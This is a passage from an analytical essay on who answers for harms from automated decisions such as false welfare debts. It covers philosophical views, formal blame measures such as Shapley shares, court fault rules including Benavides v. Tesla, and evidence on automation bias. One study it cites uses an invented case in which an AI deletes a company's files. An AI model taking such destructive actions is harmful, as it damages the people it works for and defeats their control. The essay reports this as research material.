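A vacuum does not require a large number of decisions either. The clerk might have an hour for each dispute and still lack capacity without Pell's payslips. Romanchuk and Bondar count access to original material as part of capacity, although they concentrate on volume.

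Their definition also depends on whether an institution, and not only a person, can hold authority and capacity. No single person could both cancel Pell's debt and understand how it arose, but the benefits office could do both, by questioning its supplier and asking for payslips. If institutions count, her case is not a vacuum.

### Carelessness and control over risk

Most replies to Matthias deny that a machine's unpredictability excuses the people who use it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must therefore either excuse carelessness, which is implausible, or specify which *careful* conduct becomes blameless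 because the machine acted autonomously. Königs does not rule out such cases, but he thinks they would do little harm, since careless people would still face blame, compensation claims and punishment.

Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, though he expects some of his findings to apply to it. They apply well to managers at Robodebt and MiDAS whom lawyers or colleagues had warned. They are less conclusive about people like Amsterdam's developers, because the argument depends on everyone knowing what reasonable care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection against the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with a bridge that collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but no one has settled how much testing a welfare model needs.

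In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Marc Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The two disagree mainly about the word "gap". Königs uses it to mean only that no person is responsible, and he says that if the word implied a problem, he would deny that gaps exist.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap in responsibility for what machines do. According to John Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard reasons that either a human is responsible for what a machine did, or no one is and the demand for a culprit is mistaken, so there is no gap in either case. This reasoning works for blame but not for explanation, because a tribunal's demand that the office explain Pell's debt is legitimate even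 when nobody can meet it.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, challenges the premise about control. He considers a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets. The drone's software misidentifies surrendering soldiers, and the drone bombs them. The commander controlled the *risk* of such an attack, though not the attack itself. On Himmelreich's definition, people control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without the order. The outcome can be broad, such as one wrongful attack or another.

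The definition fits a benefits office well. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 daily results are wrong, a manager who switches on automatic notices causes around 100 people a day to receive false debts, without choosing Pell as a victim. The same reasoning is a reply to Romanchuk and Bondar. Managers set G when they decide how many results to issue, and H when they decide how many reviewers to employ and what to put on the screen. They are therefore answerable for the mismatch, even when no reviewer is to blame for a particular result.

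Himmelreich sets aside the question of knowledge, so a manager who could not have known about the errors might still have an excuse. Ignorance of the mismatch is harder to excuse, because dividing 2,000 by 200 is enough to reveal it. His argument also applies only to people who have a real choice about using the system. If a minister has ordered the savings and cut the staff, much of the responsibility shifts to the minister.

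Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, find a similar problem in AI agents and attribute it to divided causes, speed and missing legal norms. But they also give a reason to doubt that nobody is responsible. Engineers call a system "autonomous" when it works without instructions at each step, which is very different from a person's moral autonomy. A firm that blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions and approved its use.

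Romanchuk and Bondar think organisations must choose how to deal with the mismatch. An organisation can issue fewer results, make someone responsible for a whole batch or for the system, or accept liability for whatever the system does. In the benefits example, the first option means cutting output by nine-tenths or employing 40 reviewers instead of four. Making someone responsible for the system is much cheaper, and it suits upstream errors because the same faulty step affects many cases.

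### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to prevent gaps by designing systems for "meaningful human control". They use a 2018 account by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which applies to the whole combination of people, software and procedures and has two conditions.

The first condition, *tracking*, is that the combined system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The reason for reclaiming a benefit is that someone earned too much while claiming it. Pell's office failed this condition because its result did not depend on when she earned her money.

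*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can and cannot do, know that others may hold them to account for it, and be able to fulfil that role. In Pell's case, the programmer had this understanding, but the role belonged to the clerk, who lacked it.

Tracing is easier to achieve on a large scale than what Romanchuk and Bondar ask for, because it requires someone to understand the system rather than each decision. One official who knew every point at which the software estimates a missing value, and who had the power to stop the notices, could meet this requirement for 2,000 results a day. That official would know about the averaging without knowing anything about Pell's job. Tracing is therefore a good answer to the vacuum for repeated errors. It helps less with a mistake in a single file, such as a mistyped number, which someone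 can find only by looking at that file.

Tracking is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it to widen responsibility for the fatal crash of Uber's test car. The car was on the road because Uber wanted to develop its technology and Arizona's authorities wanted to attract technology companies, so both deserve some blame alongside the safety driver. But Robodebt responded very well to the government's wish to save money, so the condition is useful only with a separate argument about which reasons should count. A benefits office can take much of that argument from the statute, while a private employer is freer to choose its own reasons.

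### Answering for a harm without fault

Even good design will not prevent every blameless error, such as the 30 false debts after the lost warning. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can owe an answer for a harm without deserving blame for it. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him to acknowledge his part and explain what happened, and a short answer may be enough.

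In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it. For the 30 debts, the tax office and the benefits office must both answer. The employers who filed accurate returns need not, because they had no duty to prevent false debts. Kiener concludes that AI produces an *abundance* of responsible people, since software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all have had such a duty.

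This reply is convincing about accountability because it gives a claimant someone to question even when no one was careless. It does not show that anyone was to blame, and Kiener does not say that it does. In practice, when several parties are accountable, each can also leave the explaining to another.

### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher takes the unusual position that it is sometimes good for no one to be responsible. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and any decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, may face such a choice. Danaher describes three ways people cope: they persuade themselves that the choice is not tragic (illusionism), hand it to someone else (delegation), or make it and bear the distress (responsibilisation). He argues that delegation to a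 machine can do less psychological and moral harm than the other two, but only if people accept that no one will be responsible for some of the results. He limits this claim to some responsibility gaps and some machines, and he warns that certain designs increase the burden of choice.

Few decisions about benefits, credit or jobs are tragic in this sense. Pell's payslips would have settled whether she owed the money. Even in a hospital, Danaher's argument concerns the choice between the two patients and does not excuse errors in their records. If the software listed the 50-year-old as 80 because someone had joined two files wrongly, the family would have an ordinary complaint about a preventable mistake, and the hospital should answer it.

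## The view that responsibility should be divided by degree

The clerk, the benefits office and the supplier all contributed to Pell's false debt, and each can truthfully say that the debt would not have happened without the others. A natural response is to give each a share of the responsibility. American courts divide compensation this way, and computer scientists have proposed formulas for calculating the shares. The formulas make it easier to see what someone has to assume to call a false debt "mostly the supplier's fault".

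### An example with three failures

Suppose a benefits office processes 1,000 cases. A supplier prepares the income data, a team of clerks reviews the results, and managers decide whether to hold each debt notice for a few weeks. A hold gives people time to object and halves the number harmed.

| Step | Done badly | Done well |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 100 files contain a false income | 10 files contain a false income |
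| Review | Clerks miss 90% of the false incomes | Clerks miss 40% |
| Action | Notices go out at once | A hold halves the harm |

If all three steps go badly, 100 × 0.9 = 90 people suffer harm. If all three go well, 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 people suffer harm. The failures together cause 88 extra harms, and the task is to divide these among the supplier, the clerks and the managers.

Courts usually begin with but-for causation, under which a failure caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Good data alone would have prevented 81 of the 90 harms, careful review alone 50, and a hold alone 45. These figures add up to 176, twice the 88 harms there are to divide.

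The total is too high because many of the harms needed more than one failure. Good preparation would have kept 90 false incomes out of the files. Half of those are errors that a careful clerk catches and a careless one misses, and in half of the remaining cases a hold would have prevented the harm. On average, then,

90 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5

people suffered harm only because all three steps failed, and the but-for test counts each of them three times.

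The test can also exclude errors that should count. Suppose the supplier's averaging and an operator's typing mistake were each enough to produce a false debt. The supplier and the operator can each say that the debt would have arisen without their error, so neither error passes the test.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measured responsibility in such cases by how close a party came to making the difference. An action counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under other circumstances, subject to conditions that exclude spurious cases. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other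 votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. The averaging and the typing mistake each get 1/2, because removing one error makes the other decisive.

The sum of these degrees varies from case to case. It is 6 for the six winners of the close vote and 11/6 for the eleven winners of the unanimous vote. The measure therefore still double counts the 22.5 cases that needed all three failures, because each failure was decisive in those cases and has a degree of 1.

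Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what he or she knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, a clerk who confirms debts without reading them, and has good grounds to think that one in 20 is false, has a degree of blame of 1/20 for each debt confirmed. If the clerk should have known from complaints that half were false, the degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which seem necessary for moral judgements.

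Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added the alternatives. They compare what a person did with something else that he or she could have done. Blameworthiness is the probability that the actual choice added to the bad outcome, reduced if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness = added probability × (N − extra cost) ÷ N.

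The person's overall score is the highest value of this figure among the alternatives. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. When the other two steps have failed, careless review raises the probability of harm in a case from 0.04 to 0.09, an increase of 0.05. Suppose careful review costs an extra $20 a case. With N at $100, the clerks' blameworthiness is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. With N at $25, it is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Somebody has to choose N, and in this example choosing $100 instead of $25 makes the clerks' blameworthiness four times as high.

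The probabilities can differ from the ones the person believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and they judge him by the probabilities he would have known if he had read them.

The measure fails for groups, as its inventors noticed. If many fishermen overfish a lake and the stock collapses, each may have been right to think that fishing less would not have saved it. The measure then gives each a blameworthiness near zero, although together they destroyed the fishery. The same could happen in an agency where every official reasonably believes that one more objection would change nothing.

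### Shapley shares

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) therefore start with the group. They ask how much its members could have lowered the probability of harm by coordinating, and how burdensome that would have been. A group of fishermen is very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines, but hardly to blame if they share no language.

To divide the group's blame among its members, they propose three rules:

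- the shares add up to the group's total;
- renaming the members changes nobody's share;
- a member who adds at least as much to every possible group's blame in one situation as in another has at least as large a share in it.

The only formula that satisfies all three is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. A party's share is its average added contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. In the benefits example, ignoring costs, the parties can "join" by repairing their failures one at a time. Each row below is one order, and the figures are the harms each repair prevents at that point in the order.

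| Order of repair | Data | Review | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, review, hold | 81 | 5 | 2 |
| Data, hold, review | 81 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Review, data, hold | 36 | 50 | 2 |
| Review, hold, data | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Hold, data, review | 40.5 | 2.5 | 45 |
| Hold, review, data | 18 | 25 | 45 |
| **Average** | **45.75** | **22.5** | **19.75** |

The averages add up to 88. The supplier has 52 per cent of the responsibility, the clerks about 26 per cent and the managers about 22 per cent. Dividing the harm to each person equally among the failures that were needed to cause it gives the same result.

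The shares depend on how one counts the parties, though. Suppose that the benefits office answers for both the review and the missing hold. There are now only two parties and two orders. If the supplier repairs its data first, it prevents 81 harms and the office then prevents 7. If the office goes first, it prevents 70 and the supplier 18. The averages are

(81 + 18) ÷ 2 = 49.5 for the supplier, and (7 + 70) ÷ 2 = 38.5 for the office.

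Counted separately, the office's two failures had a combined share of 42.25. Treating the office as one party lowers its share by 3.75 because of the 22.5 harms that needed all three failures. Review and hold together bear two-thirds of these harms when there are three parties, but the office bears only half when there are two. An office that had hired an outside firm to do its reviews could therefore bring the work in-house and have a smaller share than it and the firm had together, without preventing any false debts.

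A deeper objection is that blame may not always be divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much of it each ingredient supplied. On this view, it is a mistake to require that individual shares add up to the group's total. The 22.5 harms illustrate Cooper's point, since dividing them equally is a convention that nobody could derive from the files.

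*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes. In one example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. The chance of a crash with both braking was therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 of the responsibility to divide. The first car's Shapley share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, so the car that was better able to prevent the crash has the larger share.

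This feature matters for upstream errors. Suppose the clerks' screens hide the averaging, so that even careful clerks would miss 80 per cent of the false incomes instead of 40. The clerks' share then falls from 22.5 harms to 4.5, which seems right. But the calculation leaves out whoever designed the screens unless someone adds screen design as a fourth step. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

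### Avoidable and inevitable errors

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) propose a different framework in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They object that Shapley shares tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. The objection is fair if the formula counts all of a party's errors, because a clerk who handles most of the files will make most of the mistakes. It is weaker if the formula counts only errors that good work would have prevented, as in the example above.

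They consider a system in which software decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. The blameworthiness of introducing such a system is the probability of error that it adds, compared with leaving every decision to the person:

δ = max{0, P(error with the system) − P(error with the person alone)}.

An organisation can discount this figure if the system saves time or money. One then attributes a particular error by asking whether the person working alone would also have made it.

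| Type of error | Would the person alone have made it? | Did the software flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
| Inevitable, unflagged | Yes | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
| Inevitable, flagged | Yes | Yes | The person who decided |

One experiment tested this way of dividing responsibility on chest X-rays, using a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the weak classifier had not flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had flagged. The method therefore attributed only 2 of the 158 errors to the "doctor". No real doctor took part, so the experiment shows how the method assigns errors, but not how people review X-rays.

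The framework has a serious weakness when the fault lies in the data. Suppose the benefits software marks Pell's case as doubtful and sends it to the clerk. The clerk sees an income of $1,000 a fortnight, applies the formula correctly and confirms the debt. A clerk working alone from the same file would also have confirmed it. Under the framework, the error therefore counts as inevitable, and the clerk is responsible because the software flagged the case. The people who averaged Pell's income do not appear in the table, because the framework takes the input as given.

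One could compare the result with what a clerk would have decided from Pell's payslips. The error would then count as avoidable, but responsibility would move to the AI and the designer of the flagging rule, who may have had nothing to do with the averaging. The framework needs another category for errors in the input.

Better flagging also makes the reviewer look worse. If the weak X-ray model had flagged all 85 inevitable errors, the "doctor" would have been responsible for 85 errors instead of 2, although by definition those patients would have received the same wrong diagnoses. A supplier could therefore reduce its responsibility by making its software flag more cases. Qi and colleagues are right that software should refer uncertain cases to a person, but this helps only if the person has something that the software lacks.

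### Measuring how much the person adds

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) calculate a person's actual influence on outcomes, as distinct from the duties of the job. They object to the 1/(N + 1) measure because it applies in retrospect to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs to know how much influence a person will have on average over many uncertain cases.

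Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain an outcome is. In a simple system, the person's share is the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once one knows everything the automation did, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with. If the clerk always follows the software, knowing the software's result removes all the uncertainty and the clerk's share is zero. Suppose that the software finds a debt in half of the cases and the clerk reverses 2 per cent of its results, whichever way they went. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and the clerk's share is

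−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14,

or 14 per cent. A clerk who reversed 10 per cent would have a share of 47 per cent.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to autonomous weapons and conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people have major functions. They therefore regard broad policies of keeping a human in the loop as misleading. Their result makes the question in the SCHUFA ruling, how strongly banks relied on a credit score, somewhat more precise. However, the model assumes that the system's behaviour does not change over time and that the analyst knows how both the person and the machine perform, and few agencies know this.

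A person can also have a large influence on a decision without using good judgement. A clerk who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. The measure is most useful as a warning. If an organisation says that its staff make the decisions but their share is 2 per cent, it will struggle to justify disciplining them for the system's errors.

### How courts divide fault

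American courts assign percentages of fault without any of these formulas. Under *comparative fault*, a jury decides each party's share of the fault, including the injured person's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that states differ in how fault affects compensation. Some still apply contributory negligence, under which an injured person who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. Many others deny compensation only when the injured person bears at least half of the fault, or more than half, depending on the state.

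States also differ on what happens when several defendants are at fault. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one defendant. That defendant must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose a court allows Pell's claim and values her loss at $10,000. The jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the supplier, 40 per cent to the office and 10 per cent to Pell, who ignored the first letter.

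| Rule | Pell's compensation if both can pay | If the supplier is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Comparative fault, with the missing share divided in proportion | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The third rule rescales the remaining shares, so the office's 40 per cent becomes 80 and Pell's 10 per cent becomes 20. An American court did the same in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, where shares of 10 and 40 per cent became 20 and 80. The jury divides fault the same way in every row, and the results differ because of a separate decision about who should bear the risk that somebody cannot pay.

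Friedenberg and Halpern see joint and several liability in a similar way. A defendant with a small share may have to pay everything, but they do not think this means the law regards that defendant as fully to blame. Blame matters again when the defendant who paid seeks money from the others. They also report that the economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which one party's wrong affects how much damage later wrongs do, and found that it fitted some past judgments well.

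Courts also face the problem of how to count parties. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability.

A jury cannot assign fault to software, because software is not a legal person, though some jurors might want to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI deleted a company's files. Thirty-six per cent of participants in the analysis gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants moved some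 of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving all of it to the company that had deployed the AI.

Much of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion. In 26 of 95 verdicts, though, the victim or the user received a larger share than rescaling would explain. Such a shift would reduce Pell's compensation because the jury could not blame a computer. The researchers suggest making those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. A victim whose own share had grown would still lose that part of her compensation, but she could collect all the rest from the company.

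Under Colorado's new law on automated decisions, when a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between the developer and the deploying organisation according to their relative fault (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer is liable only if the organisation used the product as intended, and the law adds no new joint and several liability (Mondaq). It also voids contracts that make one party pay for another's part in the discrimination, which removes the kind of indemnity that can leave a supplier with no reason to repair a fault. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time (Davis Polk, 2026). It excludes technology for preventing fraud, so a system like MiDAS might not be covered.

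### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent division of fault between a person and an automated system followed a car crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

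McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that it should not bear the blame for a distracted driver, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it 33 per cent at fault, which left 67 per cent for McGee. The jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's part of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Since this was 33 per cent of the total, the jury must have valued the losses at about

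42.6 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 129 million dollars.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. Tesla therefore owed nearly three-quarters of the total damages, though it bore only a third of the fault. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026).

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to cancel it or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A limit based on Tesla's own share of the loss would be about $128 million and would reduce the punitive award, while one based on the whole loss would be about $387 million and leave it unchanged.

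The verdict avoids the two extremes in Elish's account of the Uber crash, where the authorities cleared the company of criminal liability but not the safety driver. McGee was plainly careless, and the jury said so while still holding Tesla responsible. The verdict is less useful as a guide to upstream errors. McGee could have seen the road if he had looked up, but no amount of attention to the screen would have shown Pell's clerk when her job began.

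### Whether causal shares are fair shares

The main objection to dividing responsibility by formula is that a share in causing a harm is not the same as a fair share of the responsibility for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that causal involvement does not by itself make someone responsible. Defenders can answer that the formulas compare what people did with what they should have done, so the employer who filed Pell's accurate tax return has a share of zero. This is true, but it makes the shares depend heavily on the standard chosen. In the three-failure example, good data preparation leaves 10 false incomes in 1,000 files. If experts decided that this was unrealistic and that a competent supplier would leave 50, the supplier's share would fall from 52 to 32 per cent and the clerks would have the largest share, at 36 per cent, even though nobody had behaved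 any differently. No one has settled how carefully a supplier should prepare welfare data, so a supplier and a benefits office could each hire an expert and arrive at court with a correct calculation in its own favour.

The formulas also treat parties alike if they contributed equally, whatever their reasons. Mark Withnell deceived other officials about Robodebt's use of averaging, and some of his colleagues may have contributed just as much by honestly believing what they heard. Most people would blame him more, and might even call him more of a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people rate intentional and foreseeable actions as more causal. A jury's percentages therefore probably mix causation with blame, which makes them harder to check than a Shapley share but closer to what a court needs.

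Causal shares can still expose a verdict that makes no sense. If even careful clerks would have missed 80 per cent of the false incomes, the actual clerks' carelessness accounts for 4.5 of 86 avoidable harms, and an office that puts most of the blame on them needs a very good argument. For preventing future harm, the simpler figures are better. A manager who can afford only one repair should compare the 81 harms that good data alone would prevent with the 50 for review and the 45 for a hold, and then consider the cost of each repair.

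Percentages work much better for money than for the other things Pell is owed. The supplier can pay 52 per cent of her compensation, but one party has to give her a full explanation and correct her whole file. The office is the obvious candidate because it holds the file and sent the notice. It could also pay her in full and recover the supplier's share afterwards, as under joint and several liability, so that Pell would not have to wait while the two argued about how to count the parties.

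## Whether reviewers can catch the errors, and whom people blame

The shares in the three-failure example depended on the assumption that careful clerks miss only 40 per cent of false incomes. Experiments can test such assumptions, and the view that human reviewers should be accountable for errors is fair only if they can detect them. Critics of this view also claim that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm, however little that person controlled.

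### Following wrong results and rejecting right ones

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's result when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review explained the bias as a problem of attention, in which people with several things to watch look less closely at whatever the machine seems to be handling.

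Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject results that are right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which hires were worse on average where managers appeared to make exceptions more often. According to the review, this does not prove that less human discretion is always better.

Both mistakes affect whether review is worth having. Suppose that software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, which is 30, but also reverses 4 per cent of the 950 correct results, which is 38. The final number of errors is

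20 + 38 = 58,

so the review has made things slightly worse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct results reversed.

With these figures, the reviewer has to reverse fewer than 3.2 per cent of the correct results to improve on the software. If the software is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. Accurate software is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve. It is also harder to monitor, because organisations mostly adopt systems that perform well, so the people overseeing them rarely see an error (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025).

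The formula counts all errors equally, but a benefits office does not have to. A false debt can ruin a claimant, while wrongly cancelling a valid debt costs the office a few thousand dollars. The office could reasonably accept wrongly cancelling more valid debts to prevent some false ones.

### What the experiments found

Older research gave reasons to doubt that reviewers can catch errors. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same work cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits. A short experiment could miss such a change.

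Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. The researchers counted how often the advice moved an expert from one side of a 25 per cent threshold to the other. It did so in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the AI corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 it talked the expert out of a correct answer. The rate of automation bias was therefore

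38 ÷ 560 ≈ 7 per cent.

Time pressure left this rate about the same but seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The researchers had to rely on simple counts because few cases were left after they filtered the data. The 7 per cent understates how persuasive wrong advice is, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

A larger trial allows a better calculation. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI, in an order that the researchers assigned at random. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 readings a pathologist adopted the AI's error and did worse as a result. That is only 0.2 per cent of all readings, but it is

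12 ÷ 120 = 10 per cent

of the readings in which there was an AI error to adopt. This is a fairly reassuring figure, although it leaves out mistakes the pathologists would have made anyway. Overall, they improved with AI more often than they got worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar mixture from a web-based study of doctors.

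Such studies mostly test whether AI helps a doctor. Testing whether a doctor is a useful safeguard requires comparing the doctor and the AI together with the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials. In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In the 2025 trial, doctors who used it scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either of the two later trials. They may still have caught some of its errors while introducing others, which an average score would not show.

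Explanations, a popular remedy, seem to help less than one would hope. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

Experience does not fully solve the problem either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given higher-quality AI. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If the same thing happens in a benefits office, more accurate software could make the most experienced clerks less likely to notice the remaining errors.

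### Errors in the file and errors behind it

A pathologist who doubts the AI can look at the slide again, but Pell's clerk had no payslips to check. Experiments with slides therefore cannot show how well reviewers catch errors made in earlier steps, and few studies seem to test this directly.

| Error | What would reveal it | Evidence that reviewers catch it |
|---|---|---|
| AI misreads a slide | The slide | Good for trained pathologists |
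| A debt claim lacks proof or is out of date | The creditor's papers | Good in one study of court cases |
| A form names the wrong patient | The medical record | One doctor's account |
| Software mishears a job interview | The recording | No experiment, only a worked example |
| Yearly pay appears as fortnightly pay | Payslips | Poor in Michigan, where staff let many such errors through |
| Cost stands in for illness | Medical data on many patients | Researchers found it, not reviewers |

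The interview example comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight. A system transcribes applicants' recorded answers and scores each applicant's fit for the job. Poor audio makes the transcript less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A recruiter who sees only "54 per cent fit" has no reason to suspect poor audio, but could notice the problem within a minute by playing the recording.

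Sometimes reviewers never see the faulty case. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which results reach the reviewers as well as on their competence. Many systems send people only the cases in which the software has low confidence. An averaged income doesn't lower the software's confidence, so Pell's case could easily bypass the clerks. The paper's experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers.

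### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Experiments also give reviewers time to check decisions, which employers may not. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurer's decision before the insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which it considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is not, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can approve the refusal.

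In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents to report that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about

300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds,

which is 100 hours for all of them. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Spending even a minute on each would have taken her more than 2,000 hours, which is over a year of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 refusals took about 10 seconds: "We literally click and submit."

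According to former employees, Cigna's doctors did not see patient records, so they had little basis for an independent opinion. Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because that term describes people who could form their own opinion but trust the machine too much.

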